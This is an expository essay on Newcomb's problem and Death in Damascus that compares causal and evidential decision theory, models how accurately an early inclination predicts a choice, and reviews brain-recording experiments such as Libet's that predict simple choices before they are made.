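# Predicting a choice from an early inclination, and whether the agent can know the prediction before acting

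## Two decision problems and the order of events

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when the results of the available options are uncertain. Some of its best-known problems include a predictor, a person or being who forecasts the agent's choice and then sets the payoffs according to the forecast. The predictor's evidence comes from a time when the agent is still deliberating or has not yet started, and an agent who leans toward one option at that time may end up choosing the other. This raises the question of how accurate the forecast can be. What the agent learns before acting also matters, because an agent who learns about the forecast can react to it.

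Suppose a predictor scans an agent's brain at nine o'clock and sees that the agent leans towards taking one box rather than two. The predictor writes down "one box", puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box and leaves. If the scan had shown a lean towards both boxes, the predictor would have left the opaque box empty. A transparent box beside the opaque one contains $1,000. The agent knows these rules and has an hour to think before taking either the opaque box alone or both boxes. During that hour, the agent may also notice the lean, learn how the scanner works or hear what the predictor wrote down. Should any of this change the agent's choice, and if it does, how does that affect the prediction's accuracy?

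### The timeline

Cases of this kind all run through the same events:

1. The predictor takes a reading, which is a measurement of the agent's state.
2. The predictor fixes a prediction and sets the payoffs to match. Nobody can alter them after this point.
3. The agent learns something about the reading or the prediction, or learns nothing.
4. The agent goes on deliberating.
5. The agent acts and receives the payoff.

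Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, separates the steps into two rooms. The predictor examines participants in the first room, then predicts and fills the boxes. Participants then enter the second room, where they have pencil, paper and ample time. The delay is essential to the puzzle because only thinking that happens before the predictor fills the boxes could influence the prediction. Schmidt's 1998 version gives the agent only a minute to decide. Neal replies that if the argument needs so short a limit, Schmidt's paper refutes itself, since it clearly took more than a minute to write.

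The time between the brain scan and the choice varies from author to author. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a demon scans the agent's brain the night before, when the agent knows nothing of the game. In Gallow's *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of an essay collection, the scan takes place several years before the choice. The payoffs have the same structure in both versions, but the agent has far more time to change in Gallow's, so it is harder to see what the predictor could have measured that would still be true of the agent at the time of the choice.

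Readers of Scientific American saw early on that the order of events matters. Gardner's 1974 column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, printed the philosopher Robert Nozick's comments on their letters about the puzzle. Several readers wrote that their choice would depend on when the prediction was made. If it was made before they had considered the problem, they would take both boxes, since their thinking could no longer affect it. If it was made after they had started thinking, they would do their best to decide on one box, so that the predictor could detect this. Some also hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both, which Nozick said gave the predictor too little credit.

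### Inclination, intention and act

The letter writers' plan depends on a difference between what an agent leans towards and what the agent does. An inclination is the option the agent leans towards at a given moment of deliberation, and it may still change. An intention is firmer, because the agent has settled on an option and stopped weighing the alternatives, at least until something reopens the matter. The act then settles the payoff. An agent might lean towards one box at nine, form the intention to take both at a quarter to ten, and take both at ten. The scanner would have read the inclination correctly at nine, but the prediction based on that reading would be false.

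A forecast can fail because the predictor misreads the agent's state or because the state doesn't lead to the act. The philosopher James Joyce rules out the second failure by definition. In his version, as Gallow reports it, each possible act has its own type of brain state at an earlier time, and the agent is certain of performing the act if and only if that state was present. The prediction then correlates with the brain state, and any error must come from the predictor. Gallow adds that if an agent's intention causally necessitates the act, the intention must also correlate with the prediction, so the agent cannot escape this correlation by changing plans late.

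An early inclination does not meet Joyce's condition, because an hour's thought may reverse it. A predictor who relies only on the inclination will be wrong whenever the agent changes their mind. To avoid these errors, the predictor must use something deeper, such as the agent's habits of reasoning.

How often that happens is disputed. Neal stipulates that participants may have thought about the boxes beforehand but are free to reconsider and may reach a different conclusion. Neal contrasts this with the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's view that the agent has in effect decided before the prediction, because later reflection only brings out a view the agent already had. Neal replies that this contradicts the ordinary observation that people do rethink and abandon their views. The observation seems right, but the accuracy of an early reading depends on how often people who face this choice change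 their minds, which the observation doesn't establish.

### Three things the agent might know

Much of the confusion about these problems comes from failing to distinguish the things an agent might know at the third step of the timeline.

The agent might know the inclination that the predictor read, even without being told, since people can often tell which way they are leaning. Neal says a participant may be aware of "an initial inclination to take one box" while still thinking.

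The agent might know the predictor's method. For example, the predictor may scan for an early inclination, or sort people by age and schooling and look up what similar people did. Knowing the method can include knowing its accuracy, which is the probability that the prediction matches the act. One can state accuracy overall, or separately for the people who perform each act.

Or the agent might know the prediction itself, for example by hearing it from the predictor or by seeing into the opaque box.

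An agent can know their early lean, how the predictor works, or the prediction itself without knowing the other two. Someone may know that they lean towards one box but not that a scanner was measuring leans. Someone else may understand the scanner perfectly but not remember which way they leaned at nine o'clock. A third person may overhear the prediction "one box" without knowing how it was made. But an agent who knows both their lean and that the predictor simply writes down whatever lean the scanner shows can work out the prediction.

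In the standard problem the agent may know something of the method but does not know the prediction. Neal adds a stricter condition. Let *B* stand for everything the agent knows while deliberating, and *R* for the predictor's accuracy. Then the condition is

P(prediction correct | one box, *B*) = P(prediction correct | both boxes, *B*) = *R*.

The agent's private knowledge must give no reason to expect the predictor to be more or less accurate than usual, whichever act the agent considers. An agent who noticed the lean may well not meet this condition. If the lean makes it nearly certain that the predictor wrote "one box", the prediction is probably correct if the agent takes one box and probably wrong if the agent takes both.

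### Newcomb's problem

The case of the two boxes is Newcomb's problem. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and Nozick brought it into print in 1969. Nozick's predictor, in the version Gardner printed, might be a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of people's brains to check a theory of terrestrial psychology. Agents who plan to let a random event decide get an empty box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the payoffs like this:

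| | Predicted: one box | Predicted: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Here, someone who takes one box gets a million if the predictor foresaw that choice, while someone who takes both gets a thousand if the predictor foresaw it.

The simple argument for taking one box is that people who do so almost always find the million. The simple argument for taking both is that the money is already in the box or it is not, and either way taking both yields $1,000 more. Of the first 148 letters from readers who tried to resolve the puzzle, 89 favoured one box, 37 favoured both, and the other 22 recommended cheating or rejected the set-up as impossible or inconsistent.

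### Death in Damascus

In the other problem, the agent wants the prediction to be wrong. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) takes it from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death, looking surprised, promises to come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight. Death finds him there the next day and explains that he had looked surprised in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

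To turn the story into a decision problem, Gibbard and Harper supposed that Death works from an appointment book compiled weeks in advance using highly reliable predictions. The man dies if and only if the book names the city he is in. He knows this, and would take being in either city as strong evidence that his appointment is there.

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, puts numbers on a version in which survival is worth 10 units of utility and the flight costs 1:

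| | Predicted: Damascus | Predicted: Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

Neither choice is better in every case. The man should go to whichever city Death is not in, but as soon as he leans towards one, the other begins to look safer.

### Two rules for choosing

Two theories compete to say what an agent should do in such cases. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose expected effects are best. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things are. Both rank acts by a weighted average of utilities. For an act *A*,

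CDT: U(*A*) = Σ P(*K*) u(*A*, *K*)

EDT: V(*A*) = Σ P(*K* | *A*) u(*A*, *K*)

The sum runs over the possible states *K*, and u(*A*, *K*) is the utility of performing *A* in state *K*. In David Lewis's version of CDT, each *K* is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on the agent's present acts. Newcomb's problem needs only two hypotheses, that the opaque box holds the million and that it is empty.

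The formulas differ only in how they weight the states. The causal formula uses P(*K*), the agent's probability for the state, which is the same for every act. The evidential formula uses P(*K* | *A*), the probability of the state given the act, so evidence for a good state raises an act's expected utility even if the act doesn't cause that state. In statistical terms, EDT concerns the average utility among agents who in fact perform an act, while CDT concerns the average utility if an outside intervention set the act (Sjölander 2026, *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*).

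Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is 90% accurate, both for people who take one box and for people who take two, and suppose utility is proportional to money. Then

V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000.

An agent who follows EDT takes one box. The calculation uses the predictor's track record as the agent's own probability, which Neal's condition on *B* allows.

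The accuracy can fall a long way before the verdict changes. With accuracy *R*, one box has the higher value when

*R* × 1,000,000 > (1 − *R*) × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

Collecting terms gives 2,000,000 × *R* > 1,001,000, or *R* > 0.5005. A predictor only slightly better than a coin is enough:

| Accuracy | V(one box) | V(both boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| 0.5005 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
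| 0.60 | 600,000 | 401,000 |
| 0.90 | 900,000 | 101,000 |
| 0.99 | 990,000 | 11,000 |

The threshold is this low because the million is so much larger than the thousand. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, the accuracy would have to exceed 0.55. Many of Gardner's readers worked out the 0.5005 themselves and saw no further problem. Nozick presumed in 1969 that everybody would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. Neal thinks Nozick was wrong and that many people would still take only one, though neither offers data.

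This result depends on the assumption that the predictor is equally accurate for both groups. Let *a* be the accuracy among people who take one box and *b* the accuracy among people who take both. By the same algebra, taking one box has the higher value only if *a* + *b* > 1.001. High overall accuracy is therefore not enough to create the puzzle. Suppose 99% of people take both boxes and the predictor writes "both boxes" every time. The predictor is right 99% of the time, but *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, so the prediction carries no information about any individual and a follower of EDT takes both boxes.

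### Why accuracy makes no difference to CDT

For CDT, let *q* be the agent's probability that the opaque box holds the million. Then

U(one box) = *q* × 1,000,000

U(both boxes) = *q* × 1,001,000 + (1 − *q*) × 1,000 = *q* × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

Taking both boxes comes out ahead by exactly 1,000 for every value of *q*, because *q* enters both lines in the same way and cancels out. *R* does not appear in either line. A more accurate predictor may well change *q*, since an agent who is sure of taking both boxes and trusts the predictor will expect the opaque box to be empty, but this does not change the advantage of taking both. Nozick pointed out that people who argue for taking both boxes expect to leave with only $1,000 and still think it is the right choice.

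Some philosophers think the argument for taking both boxes fails when the prediction is certain to be right, since the agent then seems to be choosing between $1 million and $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry rejects this because someone who takes one box is then certain to get the million, but would still have had $1,000 more by taking both.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supports the causal verdict with an imaginary friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty. The agent knows this without hearing the advice, so acting against it seems odd.

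Nozick also argued against the idea that a correlation between act and state is reason enough to prefer one box. He imagined a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One of the two carried a gene that causes both a fatal disease and a taste for scholarship. The son would prefer an academic career to professional baseball, but he chooses baseball because that would make it less likely that he has the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the choice of career cannot change who his father is. But Nozick admitted that a clear case does not settle an unclear one without an explanation of why they differ in clarity.

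Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, deny that the cases are alike, because the predictor, unlike the gene, has an accurate model of how the agent reasons. They would take one box but would not give up a harmless pleasure to avoid evidence of a bad gene. Their position requires a third theory, in which the agent chooses the output of a decision procedure that the predictor has also modelled. Their argument does not defend EDT, whose formula treats a correlation with a gene and a correlation with a prediction in the same way.

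Death in Damascus reverses the roles of the two theories. If Death is equally accurate about both cities, then V(stay) = 10 × (1 − *R*) and V(flee) = 9 × (1 − *R*) − *R* = 9 − 10 × *R*. Staying is better by 1 at every accuracy, because the danger is the same in both cities and fleeing subtracts 1 from the payoff. But for an agent who follows CDT, fleeing is better if Death is in Damascus and staying is better if Death is in Aleppo. The choice therefore depends on the agent's probability for each, and anything the agent learns about the prediction can change that choice.

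## How accurate a prediction from an early inclination can be

The prediction can be wrong if the predictor misreads the inclination or the agent has a change of mind. A simple model shows how much each reduces accuracy. Let *r* be the probability that the predictor reads the inclination correctly, and *k* the probability that the agent acts on it. Assume for now that misreadings and changes of mind are independent, and that neither *r* nor *k* depends on which way the agent leans.

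With only two options, the prediction can come true in two ways. The predictor may read the lean correctly and the agent keep to it, which has probability *rk*. Or the predictor may misread the lean and the agent then switch to the very option the predictor wrote down, which has probability (1 − *r*)(1 − *k*). So

accuracy = *rk* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *k*).

If *r* is 0.9 and *k* is 0.8, accuracy is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The 0.02 comes from lucky cases in which the scanner misreads the lean and the agent then abandons it. If the scanner reads every lean correctly, *r* is 1 and accuracy equals *k*. When agents keep to their leans more than half the time, a better scanner raises accuracy, but never above *k*, because it cannot detect a change of mind that hasn't happened yet.

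| | *r* = 0.75 | *r* = 0.90 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| *k* = 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| *k* = 0.95 | 0.725 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The formula can also be written as

accuracy − 0.5 = 2(*r* − 0.5)(*k* − 0.5).

If agents switch from their early inclination half the time, accuracy is 0.5 however good the scanner is. But EDT favours taking one box once accuracy exceeds 0.5005. If half the population leans each way, the scanner reads the lean correctly 52% of the time, and people act on their leans 52% of the time, accuracy is 0.5008, which is above that threshold.

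### When one lean is steadier than the other

People who lean towards one box may be more likely to change their minds than people who lean towards both, perhaps because the extra $1,000 becomes more tempting as the choice gets closer. Suppose a scanner detects the leanings of 1,000 people without error. It finds that 600 lean towards one box, of whom 70% keep to it, and 400 lean towards both, of whom 95% do.

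| | Take one box | Take both boxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean towards one box | 420 | 180 | 600 |
| Lean towards both boxes | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| Total | 440 | 560 | 1,000 |

The predictor is right about 420 + 380 = 800 people, or 80%. It correctly predicts the choices of 420 of the 440 people who take one box (95.5%) and 380 of the 560 who take both (67.9%). It is more accurate about people who take one box, even though people who lean towards one box are more likely to switch, because only 20 people switch to one box while 180 switch away from it.

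EDT still recommends one box. The two accuracies sum to 1.633, far above the required 1.001, and the expected utilities are

V(one box) = (420/440) × 1,000,000 ≈ 954,500

V(both boxes) = (180/560) × 1,000,000 + 1,000 ≈ 322,400.

Taking one box can still be better news even if the predictor is right less than half the time. Suppose that only 36 of the 600 people who lean towards one box keep to it, and the other 400 behave as before. The predictor is then right about only 416 of the 1,000 people. But 36 of the 56 people who take one box find the million, about 64%, compared with 564 of the 944 who take both, about 60%. That difference in the chance of finding the million is worth far more than the extra $1,000 from taking both boxes.

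Neal doubts that everyone who professes EDT would follow it when the two accuracies are far apart. If accuracy is 0.2 for people who take one box and 0.9 for people who take both, the two sum to 1.1, so EDT recommends taking one box. The agent must then leave $1,000 behind despite an 80% chance that the other box is empty. Neal supposes some would still do it, since it doubles their chance of the million from 10% to 20%.

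A predictor can be equally accurate about both groups by randomising. Neal works this out for a predictor who sorts people into categories, and the same method works for leans. If the predictor writes "both boxes" for about 22% of the people who lean towards one box, chosen at random, accuracy is about 74.8% for each group. This lowers overall accuracy by about five percentage points.

### How often people keep to a lean

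No one has measured *k* for people facing Newcomb's boxes with a real million at stake, but research on ordinary choices gives some idea of its size. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* cites reviews in which intentions explain between 18 and 23% of the variance in behaviour, a correlation of about 0.42 to 0.48. In the simple model, if every lean is read correctly and half the population leans each way, the correlation between lean and act is 2*k* − 1, so *k* would be between about 0.71 and 0.74. This conversion is rough because the questionnaires use graded scales and the behaviour often takes place over weeks.

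*From Intention to Enactment* reports a survey of exercise among 1,670 students, with a pattern like that of the thousand people above. About 67% of the students intended to exercise regularly, and just under 65% of those said they were doing so. Of the students without a firm intention, 75% were inactive. Someone predicting from intention alone would have been right about 68% of the students, including 84% of the active ones and 51% of the inactive ones. However, the students reported their intentions and current activity in the same survey, so the figures show how well the two match, not how well intention predicts later activity.

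People can also change their minds within about a second. In a perceptual task described in *An initial 'snapshot' of sensory information biases the likelihood and speed*, participants reversed their first response on 23.91% of trials, so a predictor relying on that response would have predicted the final one correctly about 76% of the time. Most reversals corrected errors, and accuracy rose from 66.95% to 80.10%. Those participants were still taking in evidence about what they had seen, whereas a person in front of the boxes usually has only arguments to reconsider.

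Based on these figures, a predictor that reads an agent's early inclination would be right roughly 65 to 75% of the time. That is more than enough for EDT to recommend taking only one box, but far below the near-certainty that many versions of the problem assume.

### Predicting the deliberation itself

The ceiling of *k* applies to a predictor who only writes down the lean. A predictor who could also identify some of the people who will switch would do better. If the predictor identified 90 of the 180 people who lean towards one box but take both, without wrongly predicting that anyone else would switch, accuracy would rise from 80% to 89%. Identifying switchers takes information about how people reason, or statistics about similar people.

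Neal argues that such methods can give good accuracy, but not near-perfect accuracy such as 0.9999. A choice may depend on whether an old memory happens to surface or a pencil breaks during a calculation. Statistics about other people are little help with such details, because no earlier participant had the same brain. To catch such cases, the predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts and the room where the participant will be thinking. The predictor would measure the participant's brain and body in detail, run the simulation faster than real time, and fill the boxes according to the simulated participant's choice.

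Present technology is nowhere near simulating a person well enough to predict their choices, and Neal thinks physics rules out a perfect simulation. Classical physics would in principle let a predictor measure every molecule and calculate what happens next, but under the no-cloning theorem of quantum physics, nobody can copy an unknown quantum state exactly. A simulation might still succeed if thinking depends only on coarser features of the brain, but nobody knows whether it does. Neal guesses that, for some participants, even a very similar simulated person could have a significant chance of choosing differently from the original. An artificial intelligence on a digital computer would be much easier to predict, since the predictor could copy its state exactly and run the copy in the same artificial surroundings. Neal sets that case aside because the standard problem is about humans, and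 the right choice for an AI may be different.

Simulation also changes what the participant should do. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not what it is made of. On this view, a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person would be conscious and have thoughts indistinguishable from the original's. So a participant who knows that the predictor uses simulation cannot tell whether they are the person in the room or the simulation. Neal gives each possibility a probability of one half.

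For the real participant, taking one box costs $1,000, as usual. For the simulated participant, "taking" one box causes the predictor to put a million in the real box. If both care about what the real participant receives, then

U(one box) − U(both boxes) = ½ × (−1,000) + ½ × 1,000,000 = 499,500.

CDT therefore recommends one box. The predictor's accuracy doesn't enter the calculation, because the difference depends only on whether the agent is the real person or the simulation. EDT also recommends one box, with an advantage of 999,000 × *R*. David Lewis had called simulation the best example of a predictive process, and Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others discussed it without noticing that the agent might be the simulation.

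The real and simulated participants may still act differently. Neal imagines a predictor who runs three simulations and predicts the majority choice. The participants then do best to randomise, taking one box with a probability of about 0.99983. This earns only eight cents more on average than always taking one box, but Neal uses it to reject the idea that they are one person who must make one choice.

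The result depends on assumptions about the simulation. If the simulated participant cares nothing for the real one, EDT and CDT disagree again. If the simulation isn't conscious, a conscious agent knows they are not the simulation, and Neal would then treat the case like prediction from statistics and take both boxes. Neal also accepts that one could deny that this is Newcomb's problem, since the agent no longer knows that the predictor filled the boxes before the choice.

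The inference from near-perfect accuracy to simulation is less secure. Neal is right that a predictor needs something like a simulation to foresee the choices of people whose thoughts vary a great deal. But by the accuracy formula, if only one person in 10,000 abandoned an early lean, a predictor could reach 0.9999 just by reading the lean perfectly. There would be no simulation and no doubt about who is choosing. The evidence on ordinary intentions makes such steadiness unlikely. Neal's argument therefore also depends on many people changing their minds in ways that simpler methods cannot foresee.

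### Before and after the scan

Some of Gardner's readers let their choice depend on when the predictor made the prediction. One can develop their idea by dividing Newcomb's problem into two stages. In the first stage, before the predictor has gained the information behind the prediction, the agent should commit to taking one box. In the second stage, taking both boxes is the rational choice. In *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, Burgess (2012) concludes more generally that one can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to perform it.

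The advice for the first stage is uncontroversial when the commitment cannot be undone. *Resolving Newcomb's Problem Perfect Predictor Case* describes a variant in which the player submits a computer program and a human predicts its choice by reading the code. People who would take one box in the original problem and people who would take both agree that the player should submit a program that takes one box. There is no second stage in which the choice could change, so *k* is 1.

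A human agent does have a second stage, and the advice for it contradicts the commitment made in the first. People who lean towards one box during the scan and then take both get the best possible result, $1,001,000. In the example, 180 of the thousand people did this. *Examining boxing and toxin* (Goldstein, 2003) describes a tormented player who wants the temperament of a one-boxer but also an "unplanned temperament-change" when the time comes to choose. The change has to be unplanned because a scanner that can detect the lean might also detect the plan.

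*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a test of whether anyone could carry out such a plan. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks for the intention at midnight, and if you had it, the money is in your account by ten the next morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. The contract forbids you to hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for not drinking.

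You cannot intend to drink the toxin while planning to change your mind after midnight, because an intention is incompatible with a plan to abandon it. At most, Kavka writes, you "intend to intend" to drink. He explains this by treating intentions as dispositions to act that are based on reasons for the act. The million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink, and you cannot form an intention just because having it would benefit you, any more than you can believe something just because believing it would benefit you.

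*So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* finds that the available explanations all appeal to this close link between intention and action, but in different ways. Its own account allows for extraordinary agents who could form the intention.

Kavka's argument rules out one way of beating the scanner. An agent who has already decided to take both boxes cannot also intend to take one, and repeating "one box" during the scan would create neither the intention nor a sincere lean, since the agent has stopped weighing the options. But a lean involves less commitment than an intention. Someone undecided may sincerely lean towards one box at nine o'clock while suspecting, from experience, that by ten they will accept the argument for taking both. They expect to change their mind but do not plan to, and Kavka gives no reason to think that impossible. A scanner that detects only leans would record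 "one box" for this person.

An agent cannot lean towards one box as part of a settled plan to take both, but an undecided agent can lean towards one box and later take both. The agent may encourage the lean beforehand, for example by dwelling on the arguments for one box. The risk is that these arguments persuade the agent so fully that the lean lasts until the choice, though the agent would still get a million.

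### Whether the choice is already settled

On the two-stage view, the agent should commit and then break the commitment. Some philosophers reject the advice to break it. In the toxin puzzle, they might argue that if the intention to drink is rational, drinking must be rational too. *On the Rationalist* (2009) points out that for drinking to be rational, the reason for it would have to outweigh all the reasons against it.

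Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, tries to resolve the difficulty within CDT by distinguishing the decision from the act. The usual causal diagram of Newcomb's problem contains the act, the prediction and the payoff. Spohn adds the decision as a separate event that may come well before the act. In the toxin puzzle, a decision made before midnight causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking the next day. Deciding, in Spohn's strong sense, includes refusing to reconsider. Since the decision to drink causes the reward, which is worth more than a day's illness, CDT recommends deciding to drink. The agent then drinks the toxin without reconsidering.

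Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. If the decision to take one box influences the prediction, the agent should decide on one box and then take it. Not every correlation matters to a choice, however. If a gene caused both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, Spohn would see no point in giving up smoking. But if the desire itself caused cancer, a rational person should not have the desire, and so should not smoke. Spohn thinks the decision in Newcomb's problem is like the harmful desire, because it affects the outcome other than through the act.

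One objection is that the player may first hear of the boxes after the predictor has filled them, so there was no earlier decision for the predictor to detect. Spohn replies that deliberation only reveals a commitment the player already had, a view Neal rejects. People have many beliefs they have never considered, such as the belief that there are no polar bears in the African wild. Spohn admits that being committed without having thought about the matter sounds strange, and that this may be the weak part of the account. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* responds to Spohn with a different causal model, which adds non-causal knowledge to the diagram, and also concludes that the player should take one box.

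Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, offer what they call a friendly amendment, treating the decision as a process that has begun by the time of the predictor's interview and ends with the act. The player may change their mind several times during it. They compare this process to a golf swing. The follow-through cannot affect the ball's flight, because the ball has already left the club. But a golfer who plans to stop the swing at that point, perhaps because of an injury, will swing differently from the start and hit the ball badly. They argue that a rational player's beliefs, desires and choices similarly cohere over time, so a player who is going to take both boxes will already have shown signs of it at the interview.

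Their argument applies only to players the predictor has examined. If a player fell ill just before the game and a friend took over, Viger and colleagues agree that the friend should take both boxes. For the original player, they think a last-minute switch to both boxes would be irrational because it would conflict with the player's psychological history. They also expect the predictor to foresee the switch. Even if every player first became convinced that they would take one box and then switched, the predictor would still be right 99% of the time.

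That figure is stipulated, and much of the argument depends on it. Spohn's account requires the decision to have been made by the time the predictor takes the reading, which in the simple model means that *k* is close to 1. Viger and colleagues allow players to change their minds, but they require a predictor who can detect signs of what the players will finally choose. A predictor who has only the early inclination meets neither condition. Of the 600 people who leaned towards one box, 180 switched to both boxes after the prediction had been made, and each of them still won $1,001,000. Most of them might simply have kept thinking and found the argument for both boxes more convincing than they had at nine o'clock, though one could call them incoherent.

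## What brain recordings reveal before a choice

Neuroscientists have predicted people's choices from recordings of their brains, at most a few seconds ahead. The choices were far simpler than Newcomb's, usually when to press a button or which of two buttons to press. But these experiments are the closest real counterpart to the scanner that detects an inclination at nine o'clock. The important results in each are the lead time, meaning how long before the choice the reading came, and how much better than guessing the prediction was.

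### Signals before simple movements

In 1983, Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked participants to flex a wrist whenever they decided to, and to note the time on a clock when they first felt the urge. According to *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, participants placed the urge about 200 milliseconds before the movement. Scalp electrodes detected a slow negative shift in voltage, called the readiness potential, starting about 550 milliseconds before the movement. The brain signal therefore began about 350 milliseconds before people thought they had decided, and Libet interpreted it as a sign of an unconscious decision.

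Libet's participants had only one movement to make, so the signal could at most indicate when they would move. It also becomes visible only when researchers align many recordings at the moment of movement and average them. Kornhuber and Deecke, who discovered the readiness potential, averaged 512 left-hand movements in 1965. Such an average doesn't show how accurately the signal predicts any single movement, so Libet's experiment provides no accuracy figure to compare with chance.

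In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008) asked participants to press a left or right button as soon as they felt the urge. They tested 36 people, selected 14 who pressed the two buttons about equally often without being told to, and analysed the data of 12. Each participant lay in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen, and watched a stream of letters that changed every half second. After each press, participants reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. A computer program learned the brain patterns that went with each button from nine of a participant's ten runs, then predicted the choices in the tenth.

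Patterns in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, carried information about the choice 7 seconds before participants made it. Blood flow lags behind neural activity, so the true lead may have been up to 10 seconds. The early predictions were right at most about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

In the simple model, 60% accuracy has more than one explanation. The scanner may have read a settled choice badly, so that *r* is 0.6 and *k* is 1. Or it may have read a slight bias perfectly, but people followed that bias only 60% of the time, so that *r* is 1 and *k* is 0.6. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. In a press release carried by idw, a German science news service, the team said it did not yet know whether people could still reverse a decision prepared in this way.

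Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, recorded 1,019 neurons in 12 epilepsy patients as they did a version of Libet's clock task. Doctors had implanted electrodes in the patients' brains to find the source of their seizures. As the reported urge approached, more and more neurons in the medial frontal lobe fired faster or slower than before. Using 256 neurons from the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements, a program could distinguish activity 700 milliseconds before the urge from resting activity more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 512 neurons from across the medial frontal lobe, accuracy was nearly 90% at 500 milliseconds before the urge and over 70% at one second before.

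No single patient supplied that many neurons, so the team pooled recordings from different patients as if they came from one brain. In one session with 37 neurons recorded together, the program was 73% accurate 500 milliseconds before the urge. These figures are for predicting whether a movement was coming, not which one, since patients in the main task always used the same finger. Three more patients could choose which hand to use, and the program predicted their choice well above chance, though from only 83 recorded units.

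### A game against a predictor

In an experiment published in 2016, Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested whether people can cancel a movement that a computer has already predicted. A program checked for the readiness potential in real time, and participants tried to move before the program detected it.

Participants sat in front of a screen with one foot near a pedal. When a circle turned green, they waited two seconds and could then press the pedal at any time. They won points for pressing while the circle was green and lost points for pressing after it turned red. Twelve people took part, but the team dropped two after the first stage because their readiness potentials were too weak for the program to detect. Each participant played 326 rounds on average.

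In the first stage, the red light came on at random. For each participant, the team used recordings from this stage to train a separate program to distinguish the 1.2 seconds before a movement from the 1.2 seconds before a round began. In the second stage, without the participants' knowledge, the program checked their brain activity every 10 milliseconds and turned the light red when it detected a coming movement. Before the third stage, the experimenters told participants that they were using the computer to try to predict when participants would move, and asked them to be unpredictable.

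| How the round ended | Random red light | Predictor, players unaware | Predictor, players told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed before any red light | 66.5% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Pressed despite the red light | 1.2% | 19.5% | 22.8% |
| Began to move but stopped | 2.2% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| Red light and no movement | 30.1% | 33.5% | 30.0% |

If any movement in a round with a red light counts as detected, the program detected about 52% of movements in the second stage and 56% in the third, compared with 5% when the light was random. But many of these detections came after the leg muscles had started working, so they were hardly predictions.

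Knowing about the predictor did not help the players escape it. They escaped about as often in the third stage as in the second, and their readiness potentials kept the same shape. In a later neurofeedback experiment, participants saw the size of their readiness potential after every movement and tried to make it smaller, but showed no sign of succeeding.

In *A Man vs. Machine Shootout Duel*, Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2014) report on an earlier version of the game with ten players. The computer detected 52% of movements, and the players consistently lost. When the team analysed the recordings afterwards, they found predictive information up to 700 milliseconds before movement. But who wins depends partly on the scoring. In the 2016 experiment, detected movements did not significantly outnumber undetected ones, even when movements that players broke off were counted in the computer's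 favour.

### The point of no return

The point of no return is the last moment at which a person can still prevent a movement from starting. In this experiment, it was about 200 milliseconds before the leg muscles became active. When the light turned red before that point, players almost never moved. When it turned red later, they could not keep themselves from starting, though they often stopped before the pedal went down. If the leg was already moving, they usually finished the press.

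The players had probably been preparing to move when the early red lights came on, and cancelled when they saw them. The team could check whether these lights were false alarms because, in 40% of the rounds in the last two stages, the program recorded its predictions without showing the light. In those rounds, many predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before a movement. When the program showed the light, movements after such early predictions almost disappeared.

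It is harder to say how many of the rounds with a red light and no movement were cancellations. The program turned the light red only when it detected a signal like the readiness potential, so the recordings from these rounds show that signal building up before the light, as they would even if the detection were a false alarm.

The 200 milliseconds also include the time it takes to see a light and react to it. Reaction times vary, which probably explains the gradual change from movements that players could stop to those they could not. Someone who changes their mind without an outside signal might be able to cancel a movement a little later.

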